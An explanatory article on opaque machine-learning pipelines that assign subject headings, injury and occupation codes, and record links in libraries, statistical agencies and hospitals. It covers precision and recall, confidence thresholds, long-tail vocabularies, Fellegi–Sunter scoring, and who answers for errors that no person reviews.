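# Opaque machine-learning pipelines in professional data work and responsibility for their errors

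## From sorting and matching by hand to automated pipelines

Opaque machine-learning pipelines are automated systems that sort, classify or match records in ways that the people relying on the results cannot trace. Libraries use them to assign subject headings to publications, statistical agencies to turn written reports into codes, and hospitals to work out which records belong to the same patient. Lawyers use them to find relevant documents in large collections, and systematic reviewers, who gather all the research on a question, use them to screen studies.

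People used to classify and link records by hand. A pipeline is a chain of automated steps that classifies or links raw records, using a trained model in at least one step. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from written rules. A pipeline is opaque when a person who relies on its output cannot find out how the system produced it. Often that person is still responsible for the output.

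### Organising, classifying and linking

The training manual *Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH* teaches cataloguers to assign a book's subject headings in two steps. The cataloguer works out what the book is about from its title, contents page and preface, then translates that into a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms. No single approved heading covers the book *Cancer morbidity and mortality among Danish brewery workers*, for example, so the Library of Congress' *Subject Cataloging Manual* (2006) gives it four: cancer in Denmark, deaths from cancer there, the diseases of Danish brewery workers, and the deaths of those workers.

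Classifying means putting a record into the categories of a fixed scheme. In *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing*, Alexander Measure (2013), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes a report of a janitor who was mopping a gym, slipped on the wet floor and broke an arm. A coder turns those few words into five numbers: 37-2011 for the occupation, 111 for a fracture, 422 for a fall from slipping, 420 for the arm and 6620 for the floor. Once every report is coded this way, a statistician can count falls.

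Linking, or record linkage, means deciding which records refer to the same person, organisation or thing. Suppose a hospital holds one record for Katherine Reed, born 3/4/1961, and another for Kathy Reed-Jones, born 4/3/1961, with a different address but the same telephone number. A records clerk might reason that Kathy is short for Katherine, that people marry and move, and that somebody probably swapped the day and the month. If the clerk links the records of two different women, one woman's allergies end up in the other's chart, and if the clerk fails to link two records of the same woman, her doctor sees only part of her history.

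### What the hand worker could do when challenged

Suppose a reader complained that a history of brewing had a chapter on beer duties but no heading for taxation. The cataloguer could cite the Library of Congress convention, taught in *Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH*, that a topic gets a heading if it makes up at least 20 per cent of the work, and explain that one short chapter falls below that threshold. The reader could reply, for example, that the chapter was longer than it looked, or that the book fell under an exception, such as the one in the Library of Congress manual for people, organisations and other named things that are critical to the book as a whole, however few pages they get. If the reader was right, the cataloguer would reopen the record and add the heading. Under the manual's instruction on geographical headings, a cataloguer who opens a record to fix an error must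 also bring its outdated headings into line with current rules.

These rules are still in force. In February 2026, the Library of Congress revised its instructions on assigning headings and changing them in existing records. The US Government Publishing Office's guidelines, *Subject Cataloging* (2021), make cataloguers responsible for assigning headings correctly and require them to follow the Library of Congress manual.

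Not every choice in manual work came from a rule. The training manual lists "cataloger's judgment" among the factors in the work and states that a cataloguer's background knowledge and culture shape it. But the cataloguer could still give a reason for a choice, as could the injury coder (the report mentions a wet floor) and the records clerk (the telephone numbers match). Someone else could then check that reason against the book, the report or the two records.

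### One record's way through a pipeline

Suppose an employer reports that an "assistant mechanic" has been injured. At intake, the system files the form as a new case. Text extraction then turns the form into plain text. A typed form needs little work, but an e-book needs more. In *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library*, Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues explain that the library has to convert PDF and EPUB files first.

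Later steps cannot use information left out at this stage. The National Library of Medicine (2024), which runs MEDLINE, the US database of medical articles, gives its system only titles and abstracts because publishers' licences do not allow more. The system does worst on the headings for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over. The library says this is probably because abstracts often do not give ages precisely enough.

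The next step is the model, which for this task is a classifier. It assigns a record to one or more categories of a fixed scheme. Measure gives a toy version that recognises only three words, "nurse", "assistant" and "mechanic". The job title in the example contains only the last two, so it becomes the numbers 0, 1 and 1. For each possible code, the classifier multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. It then converts the sums into probabilities that total 1. In the example, code A gets 0.05, code B 0.25 and code C 0.70. The weights come from training data, which are records that people have already coded. A computer adjusts the weights until the model's answers closely fit the human ones.

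The 0.70 is a confidence score, the number a model attaches to its answer. It looks like a probability, but answers with that score may not be right 70 per cent of the time. The institution also sets a threshold, the score above which it accepts an output without human review. With a threshold of 0.60, it accepts code C, but with a threshold of 0.80, a person reads the report and picks a code. A higher threshold lets fewer mistakes through and leaves more work for the staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used such a threshold since it began machine coding with its 2014 survey.

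Publication comes last, when the code joins thousands of others in a statistical table. But publication can also come before checking. MEDLINE's system adds its headings within 24 hours, and curators then check a subset of the articles over roughly the next two weeks, so searchers can use a heading before anyone has looked at it.

Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) held workshops with AI practitioners and argue in *Everybody knows what a pothole is* that the word "pipeline" hides how fragmented, repetitive and changeable the human work on data is. Before a pipeline could process the assistant mechanic's report, people had to collect, clean and label the model's training examples, and much of that work took judgement.

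### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well a classifier works, an institution needs a gold standard, a set of records whose correct category or link it takes as known. It runs the classifier on gold-standard records that it kept out of the training data and counts the right and wrong results. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 injury reports and a single category, "fall".

| | Really a fall | Not a fall |
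|---|---|---|
| Classifier chose "fall" | 80 | 20 |
| Classifier chose something else | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of the items a system selected that are correct. The classifier selected 100 reports and 80 of them were falls, so precision is 80/100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the correct items that the system found. There were 120 falls and it found 80, so recall is 80/120, or about 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

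F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.80 × 0.67) / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 would have an ordinary average of 0.55, but its F1 is only 0.18. Plain accuracy can be much more misleading. The classifier in the table gets 940 of 1,000 reports right but misses a third of the falls.

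All these numbers depend on the gold standard, and many gold standards are earlier human work. The National Library of Medicine tests its system against headings that its indexers once assigned, but acknowledges that these are not a true gold standard, because two indexers will often index the same article differently. It therefore had indexers review 185 articles and judge each disagreement between the machine and the original indexing. They found only 12 per cent of the machine's extra headings truly wrong, and rated almost two thirds as equal to the original indexing or better. Counting those as correct raised precision from 72 to 88 per cent, while recall rose by only two points, to 69 per cent.

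That is a large correction from a small sample. The indexers were also judging headings already supplied to them, which may have made them generous, and the library had no plans to publish the evaluation. Still, it is good evidence that some of the mistakes in a raw precision figure can be harmless differences of opinion.

### From keyword rules to language models

Early systems used rules that people wrote. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) gives the example of a rule that assigns the janitors' code to any job title containing the word "janitor". This rule would miss most janitors and cleaners. The 2011 injury survey had 10,325 cases of them, under more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80 per cent of the cases had a title with neither "janitor" nor "cleaner" in it. Adding rules helps but takes a lot of work. The US Census Bureau spent 192 person-months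 on a rule-based system for coding industries and occupations, while a machine-learning system for the same job took 4 person-months and performed better.

MEDLINE also moved from manual to automated indexing, but more slowly. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. In 2002, a tool suggested headings to human indexers. From 2022, a largely rule-based program did all the routine indexing, until a neural network replaced it in 2024. The rule-based program matched words in the abstract against a dictionary and then applied hundreds of hand-made rules. For instance, the word "patients" triggered the heading for humans, except in veterinary journals.

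The neural network learned from articles that people had indexed and doesn't use such a list. It estimates the probability of each heading from many features of the text at once. According to the National Library of Medicine, recall rose from 49 to 72 per cent and precision from 74 to 76. The network no longer indexes "the elephant in the room" under elephants, but it still makes errors with figurative language. Giustini and colleagues cite a study of 1,705 records in which "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name, and the network had indexed 135 of them under the fruit.

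Unlike rules, the network also needs many examples of how a heading is used when the library adds it to its vocabulary, and people no longer index enough articles by hand to supply them. The library therefore went back to word matching and rules for new headings.

The newest tools are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can classify or match records from written instructions. A librarian can ask one for subject headings without first assembling training data, but the LLM may invent a plausible heading that is not on the approved list. *Better Recommendations* (2025) therefore checks each suggestion against the Library of Congress's online list and returns the result to the model so it can try again.

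Other researchers combine LLMs with older methods. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025), a conventional model first estimates how many headings a book should have, and that estimate guides how many the LLM generates. In *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task*, Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2025) kept their established indexing toolkit and used small LLMs to translate records, generate extra training examples and rank the candidate headings. A single output may now have passed through several kinds of model.

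### Why institutions automated

The most pressing reason to automate was volume. MEDLINE added 734,052 indexed citations in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023 (Amar-Zifkin et al., 2025). The backlog of unindexed articles had at one point passed 850,000, and new articles waited one to three months for their headings, compared with a day after automation. Human cataloguers would never have handled some material. Poley and colleagues give the example of journal articles, of which the German National Library took in more than 1.9 million in digital form in 2023.

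Coding the roughly 300,000 reports in the annual US injury survey by hand took an estimated 25,000 hours, at about five minutes per report, not including time spent checking for errors.

Hand work was also less consistent than its reputation suggested. In one test, Measure hid the existing codes of 1,000 injury cases and gave each case to three trained coders. On average, they chose the original code 64.4 per cent of the time for occupation and 47.6 per cent for the event that caused the injury. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes a later exercise in which pairs of regional coding experts agreed 70.4 per cent of the time.

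Not all of this is carelessness. If a form gives the occupation as "firefighter/paramedic", and the scheme has one code for firefighters and another for paramedics, two sensible people can easily choose different codes. But anyone who objects to a pipeline because it makes mistakes has to compare it with people, who also made many. Measure estimates that the Bureau's neural network made 39 per cent fewer errors than the manual process, including its reviews.

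A model trained on human decisions learns some of their inconsistency. The National Library of Medicine found its network most reliable on the headings that indexers had always used the same way, and poor on subheadings, where indexers had agreed least.

### Who answers for the output

When a user complained about a wrong heading under MEDLINE's rule-based program, the staff could look for the word that had triggered it and the rule that had allowed it, then change the rule. The library still reads and answers every complaint and can still correct a record, but the neural network has no such rule to look up. The staff can say that the heading was statistically likely given what the network learned from past articles, but that is true of every heading it assigns, right or wrong.

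A person may not have seen the record either. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, the library's official newsletter, people also curate roughly one third of the automatically indexed articles.

Suppose a doctor's literature search misses an important study of newborns because the pipeline left off the heading for newborns. The doctor relied on the headings, as MEDLINE users are encouraged to do. No curator opened the record. The engineers chose the network and its training data, but not this article's headings. The network learned from the past decisions of indexers, who were working on other articles. The library knew the system was weak on this heading when it put it into service, and said so publicly. All of them had some part in the omission and none of them can explain it, so it is hard to say who should answer for it.

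## How a pipeline assigns categories to records

Pipelines differ in whether a person looks at a record before it gets its category. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a model codes most injury reports and people code the doubtful ones. The German National Library's system writes subject categories straight into the catalogue, and librarians check samples afterwards.

### From an injury report to six codes

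For each injury, the Bureau's survey collects the worker's job title and a few short answers about what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was, and what object or substance caused it. Each report, like the one about the janitor's broken arm, gets codes for the occupation, the nature of the injury (such as a fracture), the part of the body, the event (such as a fall) and the source (such as the floor). Some also get a sixth code for a secondary source.

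For each of these six tasks, the model calculates a probability for every possible code. Until the 2017 survey, the Bureau used logistic regression, the method behind the three-word toy classifier for the "assistant mechanic". The Bureau's version had many more inputs, including single words, pairs of neighbouring words, four-letter word fragments and the employer's industry.

In *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, David Oh (2024), a data scientist at the Bureau, describes two problems that these inputs only partly solved. The first is word order, since "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man" contain the same words but describe different accidents. Word pairs help because only the first description contains "man fell". The second is that employers misspell words. One wrote "lansaper" for "landscaper", and the two spellings share only one four-letter fragment, "aper".

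In 2018, the Bureau switched to a neural network that builds each word from its letters and processes the words in order. A single network handles all six tasks, which makes sense because the codes are related (for example, a strain often goes with overexertion). Measure tested an early version on 1,000 cases. Three experts coded each case independently, and the national office settled their disagreements. The network assigned the right occupation in 78.6 per cent of cases, against 68.3 per cent for the original manual process. On the hardest task, coding the event, the network was right in 69.8 per cent of cases and the manual process in 52.4 per cent.

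Since the 2021 survey, the Bureau has used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. The Bureau took a model that others had trained on a large body of text and trained it further on injury reports. Oh warns that the original training text included unfiltered material from the internet, so the model may contain biases from that material.

The pipeline compares the probability of the top code for each task with the threshold and sends any code that falls below it to a human coder. One report can therefore have an occupation code assigned by the model and an event code assigned by a person. The table gives the percentage of each type of code that the model assigned in selected years, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

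| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

The Bureau first used the model to assign about a quarter of occupation codes and left all other coding to people. By 2019, the model was assigning about 85 per cent of all codes, and for 2021 and 2022 about 92 per cent. The table also shows sharp drops in the model's share in 2020 and 2023.

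### When the cases or the categories change

Covid caused the first drop. Private employers reported about 10,800 respiratory illnesses for 2019 and 428,700 for 2020. The model had no Covid cases in its training data, but it could still have assigned them codes. Its probabilities must total 1 across the codes in its training data, so even a new illness gets a most probable code, whose score may still meet the threshold.

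The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore had people code every 2020 case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". This was sensible, but it relied on staff already knowing about the pandemic and what employers would call it. The rule would have missed a report that said only "tested positive after outbreak on ward". The Bureau says it later added Covid cases to the training data and went back to coding them automatically.

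In 2023 the Bureau changed the categories themselves by adopting a new version of its injury classification, which covers every code in the table except occupation. In Measure's example of the janitor who slipped on a wet gym floor, the fracture has code 111 and the fall has 422. In Oh's 2024 version of the same accident, the codes are 124 and 4312. Old training examples have the old codes, so the Bureau had to convert them. Some conversions are easy, but when a new scheme splits a category in two, someone may have to read the old reports again.

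Measure had warned in 2017 that a new scheme might force a return to hand coding until there was enough new training data. That seems to be roughly what happened. The model's share of nature codes fell from 95 to 72 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and its share of the other four injury codes fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Its share of occupation codes, which come from a different scheme, rose from 83 to 89 per cent. If the reports had become harder to understand, that share would probably have fallen too.

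The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first statistics under the new scheme in January 2026, in *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). They include the first specific code for the novel coronavirus, which the Bureau had needed most in 2020. Because the scheme changed, users cannot directly compare the detailed figures with those for earlier years.

The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the system as deployed and not "high impact", and describes staff as focusing on complex or uncertain cases. The latest published figures for the model's share are for 2023. The next detailed case statistics, for 2025 and 2026, are due in 2027, according to the November edition of *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

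### How a threshold moves errors out of sight

Lowering a threshold saves work but changes who makes the errors. The following invented numbers compare two thresholds for the same 10,000 records.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model codes | 7,000 records at 95% accuracy | 9,000 records at 91% accuracy |
| People code | 3,000 records at 80% accuracy | 1,000 records at 75% accuracy |
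| Model's errors | 350 | 810 |
| People's errors | 600 | 250 |
| Total errors | 950 | 1,060 |

When the model also categorizes 2,000 harder records and people keep only the hardest 1,000, accuracy falls for both, even though neither has become worse at categorizing.

Total errors rise by 110, or about 12 per cent. But the errors in records that no person looked at rise from 350 to 810, which is more than double. In return, the institution saves about 167 hours if a record takes five minutes to code by hand.

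The increase in total errors comes entirely from the 2,000 records that moved from people to the model. People made 350 errors on them (600 minus 250), and the model made 460 (810 minus 350). If the model were better than people on these records, as Measure's results suggest it could be, and made only 300 errors, the total would fall from the original 950 to 900. The number of errors that nobody had a chance to see would still rise, from 350 to 650.

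Automation can make an institution's data more accurate while leaving its staff less aware of the errors that remain. A coder who reads reports all day may notice that several describe an unfamiliar illness, but nobody has that chance with the reports that the model codes.

### Two methods at the German National Library

The German National Library's system, EMa, has run since 2022. Every day it collects a list of new publications, extracts their text, fetches their titles and identifies their language, because German and English texts need different models. It then passes the text to Annif, an open-source toolkit from the National Library of Finland, which suggests categories and subject terms. EMa writes the results into the catalogue.

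Librarians check samples of the results, not every one. Staff described this system of quality checks in interviews for *Automated Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Mergel, Kühler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, EMa assigned subject categories to about 1.3 million digital publications, probably too many for librarians to read.

The system puts each publication into one of about 100 broad categories, such as law or medicine. It also gives some publications several narrower terms from the GND, an authority file that German-speaking libraries share. About 1.4 million GND entries are available for subject indexing, including people, places and organisations as well as topics.

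For the specific terms, EMa combines two methods. The supervised method uses publications that librarians have already indexed to calculate which words tend to go with which terms. It could give a book the term for strikes even if the text mentions only walkouts and picket lines, provided enough earlier books about strikes used those words. But it cannot suggest a term that was missing from its training data.

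The lexical method compares the words in a text with the terms in the vocabulary. The GND has an entry for the Copley Medal, a scientific award. If a book mentions the medal, the method can find that entry even if no librarian has ever used it. But the book may be a biography that mentions the medal once, so the method also ranks its matches, using clues such as how often a term occurs, where it first appears and how widely it is spread through the text.

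Rare terms are the main reason for using both. Poley and colleagues counted how often each of the 1,402,967 usable GND terms occurred in the library's catalogue:

- 84.2 per cent had never been used in the collection.
- 11.9 per cent had between one and nine uses.
- Only 997 terms, or fewer than one in a thousand, had at least 1,000 uses.

This pattern of a few very common labels and a huge number of rare ones is called a long tail. It leaves the supervised method with no examples for almost 1.2 million terms. The same problem appears in the 136,569 records from a German technical library that D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) gathered in *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*. Of the 207,001 topic terms in the GND, only 41,218 appeared in those records. The researchers divided the records into training, development and test sets, and only 6,164 terms appeared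 in all three.

Poley and colleagues tested the combination on 10,682 German publications. It contained one lexical model and three supervised models, which they had trained on full texts, titles and tables of contents. On their own, the supervised models had F1 scores of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.36, and the lexical model had a score of 0.24. The combination scored 0.47. Some of that gain probably came from combining the supervised models with each other rather than from adding the lexical one.

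An F1 of 0.47 is less poor than it sounds, because the score counts a term as an error whenever the original librarian did not choose it. When subject experts rated terms from an earlier combination, they called 38 per cent very useful, 30 per cent useful, 22 per cent slightly useful and 10 per cent wrong.

The test accepted up to seven terms for each publication, with a minimum confidence score of 0.04. Scores from different systems are not on the same scale, so this threshold can't be compared directly with one for injury codes, where 0.04 would be alarmingly low. The thresholds also have different effects, since the Bureau sends low-scoring reports to a person, while the library's automatic workflow leaves low-scoring terms out of the catalogue. A higher threshold at the library would exclude more wrong terms but also more right ones, without giving librarians extra work.

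### Checking the library's categories in live use

The broad categories are easier to assign because there are only about 100 of them and each publication gets one. But some have far less training data than others. The German model had 387,492 training texts for medicine and 135 for "history of other regions".

Poley and colleagues checked how this model performed in daily use between August 2023 and March 2024, when it classified 58,828 German digital publications. They compared the model's category with a librarian's for the 6,571 publications that had both. The two agreed for 5,289 of them, or 80.49 per cent.

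Scores for individual categories varied widely around the average. Law had an F1 of 0.95 and medicine 0.85, but 51 categories scored below 0.7. Those 51 made up more than half of the categories in use but only 17 per cent of the publications in the sample, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Their low scores still matter a great deal to someone who works in one of those fields. The worst results are not very informative, because the six categories with an F1 of zero contained only seven publications between them.

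The Bureau's network had a similar weakness. It chose the right occupation 78.6 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.56. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones. The manual process scored lower, at 0.46, so rare codes were hard for people too.

A more serious problem with the library's 80.49 per cent is that the 6,571 publications were not a random sample. The library stopped cataloguing the subjects of digital publications by hand in 2010, so the human categories in the check came from printed editions of the same works. Works that exist only online could not be in the sample. They may differ in subject, length or style, and the model may do better or worse on them. The check also covered only German publications, whereas in 2023 EMa classified about six English digital publications for every German one, using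 a separate model for the English ones. The result is therefore good evidence about German works that also appeared in print, but much weaker evidence about other publications.

Wrong categories can also be hard to notice. In *AI-Supported Automated Subject Indexing and Metadata Management with Annif and Finto AI* (Schumann and Mergel, 2026), a staff member at the National Library of Finland said that Annif now makes fewer obvious mistakes, but that hidden ones were their biggest concern. They thought less experienced users would find these harder to spot.

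### Large language models for subject indexing

LLMs seem well suited to the long tail of rare terms. Their general training covers many topics, so they may be able to suggest such a term without any examples from the library's catalogue.

In *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) report a German National Library test of ten methods for assigning keywords, using 4,651 scientific publications. One method, the LLM ensemble, gives several LLMs a few examples of indexed publications and prompts each for keywords. It then matches the keywords to the GND, so that it cannot put an invented term into the catalogue, and combines the models' suggestions by vote.

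The researchers calculated each method's F1 score against the terms that librarians had originally assigned. For six of the methods, they also had subject experts rate the top five suggestions on a scale from false to very useful, and used the ratings to calculate a version of F1 that gives partial credit. The results below are for three methods when given only a publication's title.

| Method | F1 against original terms | F1 from expert ratings | Time per title |
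|---|---|---|---|
| XR-Transformer (supervised) | 0.467 | 0.530 | 10.5 ms |
| Omikuji (supervised, used in EMa) | 0.417 | 0.499 | under 1 ms |
| LLM ensemble | 0.382 | 0.576 | 998 ms |

The LLM ensemble ranked last of the three on one measure and first on the other. The experts did not rate many more of its terms very useful, but they rated more of them useful or slightly useful and fewer false. The ensemble also scored highest on full texts when the researchers gave rare terms more weight, with 0.362 to XR-Transformer's 0.339.

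The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the experts rated each method on a different set of 500 to 600 publications to avoid seeing the same one twice. The LLMs were also open models from 2023 and 2024, and Kähler and colleagues call their results a snapshot. But an earlier competition produced the same split. Kluge and Kähler (2025) report in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* that the LLM ensemble came fourth in the automatic scoring and first in the ratings by indexing experts.

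The main objection to the ensemble is its speed. Kähler and colleagues consider it too slow to process large amounts of data every day. This seems a little harsh for titles alone, since the 1.3 million digital publications from 2023 would take about 15 days at one second each. The objection is stronger for full texts, because processing time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A library can combine LLMs with conventional methods. Suominen and colleagues used small LLMs to support Annif's conventional methods and came first in the overall automatic scoring of a later competition that emphasized computational efficiency.

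### Large language models for occupation coding

Conventional occupation coders typically get 46 to 79 per cent of codes right on records from the same source as their training data, but only 17 to 26 per cent on records from elsewhere. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to avoid this drop by using no coded records for training. Their system searches the official index of occupations for likely codes, and an LLM then chooses between them.

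In a test on 36,062 job descriptions from a health study in Asia, the new system matched the human code 42.6 per cent of the time at the most detailed level, compared with 17.7 to 26.0 per cent for three older tools. Part of this advantage came from extra information, since the older tools used only job titles and the new system also used descriptions of tasks, employers and products. Human coders at different centres in the same study agreed with each other 51 to 56 per cent of the time, so the system was closer to human performance than the 42.6 per cent figure alone suggests.

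The system's accuracy varied widely between occupations. It correctly coded 95.1 per cent of primary school teachers but only 2.3 per cent of bookkeepers. It put more than half of the bookkeepers under a neighbouring code for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. Whether such errors matter depends on what the codes are used for. Langezaal and colleagues wanted to know which workers had been exposed to hazards such as dust and metals, and neighbouring jobs often have the same hazards. Across 12 hazards, the system's codes correctly showed whether a worker had been exposed in a median of 93.3 per cent of cases. They were less reliable for workers who had been exposed, and identified only 72.7 per cent of those exposed to aromatic solvents.

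The US Census Bureau already uses an LLM for this kind of work. Its American Community Survey collects more than two million descriptions of jobs and industries a year. According to Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, the Bureau tried a search-based approach similar to Langezaal and colleagues', but chose to train an LLM on records that its clerks had coded in 2024. The model went into use in late 2025. It can assign only codes from the official lists, and it assigns industry and occupation together, so a healthcare job becomes more likely if the employer is a hospital, for example.

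The Census Bureau set the threshold at 0.82 because this gave an error rate of about 6 per cent, the most it allows its human coders. The share of cases in which the machine could assign both codes rose from 28 to 52 per cent, so clerks handle about 500,000 fewer cases a year. A run now takes about six hours instead of 20 minutes.

The search-based approach can use a new job title as soon as someone adds it to the index, but it sometimes returns a plausible but wrong match. The trained model is more consistent, though Beckhusen and colleagues say that it can perform poorly on new occupations and takes a long time to update. They also found that simple text matching or fixed rules handle some answers better and more cheaply than an LLM.

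## How a pipeline decides that two records belong together

A classifier can deal with each record on its own, but a linkage pipeline has to compare records with each other. This is easy in Scandinavia, where hospitals, courts, schools and tax offices all use the same identity number for each resident. Many other countries have no such number. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) reports that Britain has one number for tax, another for health care in England and a third for health care in Scotland, and that schools do not reliably record any of them. Pipelines there have to rely on names, dates of birth and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

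Linkage usually takes four steps. Blocking selects the pairs of records worth comparing, comparison measures how well their fields agree, scoring turns that agreement into a number, and clustering groups the linked records by person or company.

### Blocking and comparison

Comparing every record in one file of a million people with every record in another of the same size takes a trillion comparisons. Blocking reduces this number by comparing only records that have something in common, such as a postcode. Records in different blocks therefore never get a score, however similar they are. If the pipeline blocks on postcodes and a clerk mistypes one, the pipeline misses the match, and no later step can recover it.

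*EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that blocking, which limits comparisons to records in the same group, can lower or raise accuracy. In a test that linked Californian political candidates to voter records, blocking on surnames lowered accuracy from 99 to 96 per cent, because surnames varied between the files and the right voter sometimes ended up in another block. Blocking on country raised accuracy from 84 to 93 per cent in a test that linked political parties to their English names. Several countries have a Socialist Party, and blocking stopped the Portuguese one from being matched to the Spanish one.

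Comparison has to allow for small differences between records. Phonetic codes such as Soundex reduce a name to a letter and three digits, so Reed and Reid both become R300. Other methods score the similarity of two names by counting the character changes needed to make them identical. Names alone are rarely enough to establish a match, a problem the US credit agency TransUnion encountered when it compared its customers with a government watch list by name alone.

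The simplest way to use these comparisons is a fixed rule. England's national hospital database links two admissions if they agree on certain combinations of health service number, date of birth, postcode and sex. Two people rarely share a whole combination, so such rules make few false matches (links between records of different people). But a single typing error can cause a missed match, where the pipeline fails to link two records of the same person.

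### Scoring a pair

In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a method that weighs the evidence from each field instead of demanding full agreement. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Errors and changes keep it below 1.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. For sex it is about 1/2 and for month of birth about 1/12, so agreement on the month is stronger evidence.

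Each field then gets a weight:

- If the field agrees, the weight is log2(m/u).
- If the field disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

The pipeline adds up the weights. In the following invented case, two records have the same surname and birth year but different postcodes.

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | log2(0.95/0.001) = 9.89 |
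| Birth year | Agrees | 0.98 | 0.012 | log2(0.98/0.012) = 6.35 |
| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.9 | 0.0005 | log2(0.1/0.9995) = −3.32 |
| Total | | | | 12.92 |

Every point doubles the odds of a match, so a total of 12.92 multiplies them by about 7,760. The final odds also depend on the odds before anyone compared the fields. Suppose the second file contains the right person and 100,000 others. The prior odds for any one record are then 1 to 100,000, and the new odds are 7,760 to 100,000, a probability of only about 7 per cent.

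Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 strangers, about 1.2 will match on surname and birth year by chance (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.012), and nearly all of those will have a different postcode. The right person's record has only a 9 per cent chance of matching on surname and birth year but not on postcode (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.1). A record that fits this pattern is therefore much more likely to belong to a stranger.

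If the postcodes had agreed, the total would have been about 27 and the probability of a match above 99.9 per cent. If the file had held records of only 1,000 other people, the original total of 12.92 would have given a probability of 89 per cent. A threshold that works well for a small town's records can therefore produce mostly false matches in a national file.

The method also assumes that, given whether two records match, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another. Families break this assumption. A mother and daughter in the same house share a surname and a postcode for the same reason, but the formula counts each as separate evidence. According to *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021), such violations do fairly little harm if the institution uses the weights only to rank pairs, and more if it turns them into probabilities.

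An institution rarely has enough known matches to calculate m and u directly, so it usually estimates them with an algorithm. The algorithm guesses which pairs of records match, calculates m and u from those guesses, uses these values to improve the guesses, and repeats until the values barely change.

The last decision is where to set the threshold for linking a pair. Many institutions use two thresholds. The pipeline links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, gives an example with a single threshold. At a weight of 15, fewer than 1 per cent of the links are false, but the pipeline misses 40 per cent of the true matches. At −5, it finds 90 per cent of the true matches, but 30 per cent of its links are false.

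The right threshold depends on how the linked records will be used. A hospital that uses them to decide which drugs to give should choose a high threshold, since a false match could lead to a patient getting someone else's treatment. A screening programme might prefer a lower one and accept that some invitations will go to the wrong people.

### From linked pairs to people

People often have more than two records, so the pipeline must turn its links into clusters, each meant to contain all the records of one person. The obvious method is to follow the links, so if record A matches B and B matches C, all three go together, even if A and C look nothing alike. One false link can therefore cause many errors. If it joins two people with ten records each, the resulting cluster has 100 pairs of records that do not belong together.

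A pipeline can avoid such chains by comparing each new record with only one representative of the cluster, but it misses more true matches. For example, a woman's oldest record may have her maiden name and her parents' address, and her newest record may have neither. Doidge and colleagues distinguish splitting, where one person appears in the data as several, from merging, where several people appear as one. The share of correct pairs does not show how often either error occurs.

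### When a language model makes the comparison

With enough training data, machine learning can link records more accurately than the Fellegi–Sunter method, though Doidge and colleagues found few large comparisons and considered record quality more important than the choice of method. Language models remove much of the need for training data because they already encode many of the facts a human clerk would use.

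Dasanaike's system first retrieves perhaps 50 to 80 possible matches for a record, some for their similar meaning and others for their similar spelling. A second language model reads the record alongside each possible match and scores the pair. The system matched Airlines for America to the Air Transport Association of America, the organisation's name until 2011, and the French party Lutte ouvrière to "Workers' Struggle". It linked 99 per cent of the candidates to the right voter, compared with 23 per cent for fastLink, a program based on the Fellegi–Sunter method.

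That gap probably exaggerates the general advantage. The test relied mainly on names, while the Fellegi–Sunter method gets much of its strength from combining several fields. Dasanaike's system also always accepts the highest-scoring match, so it will link a politician who is not in the voter file to somebody else.

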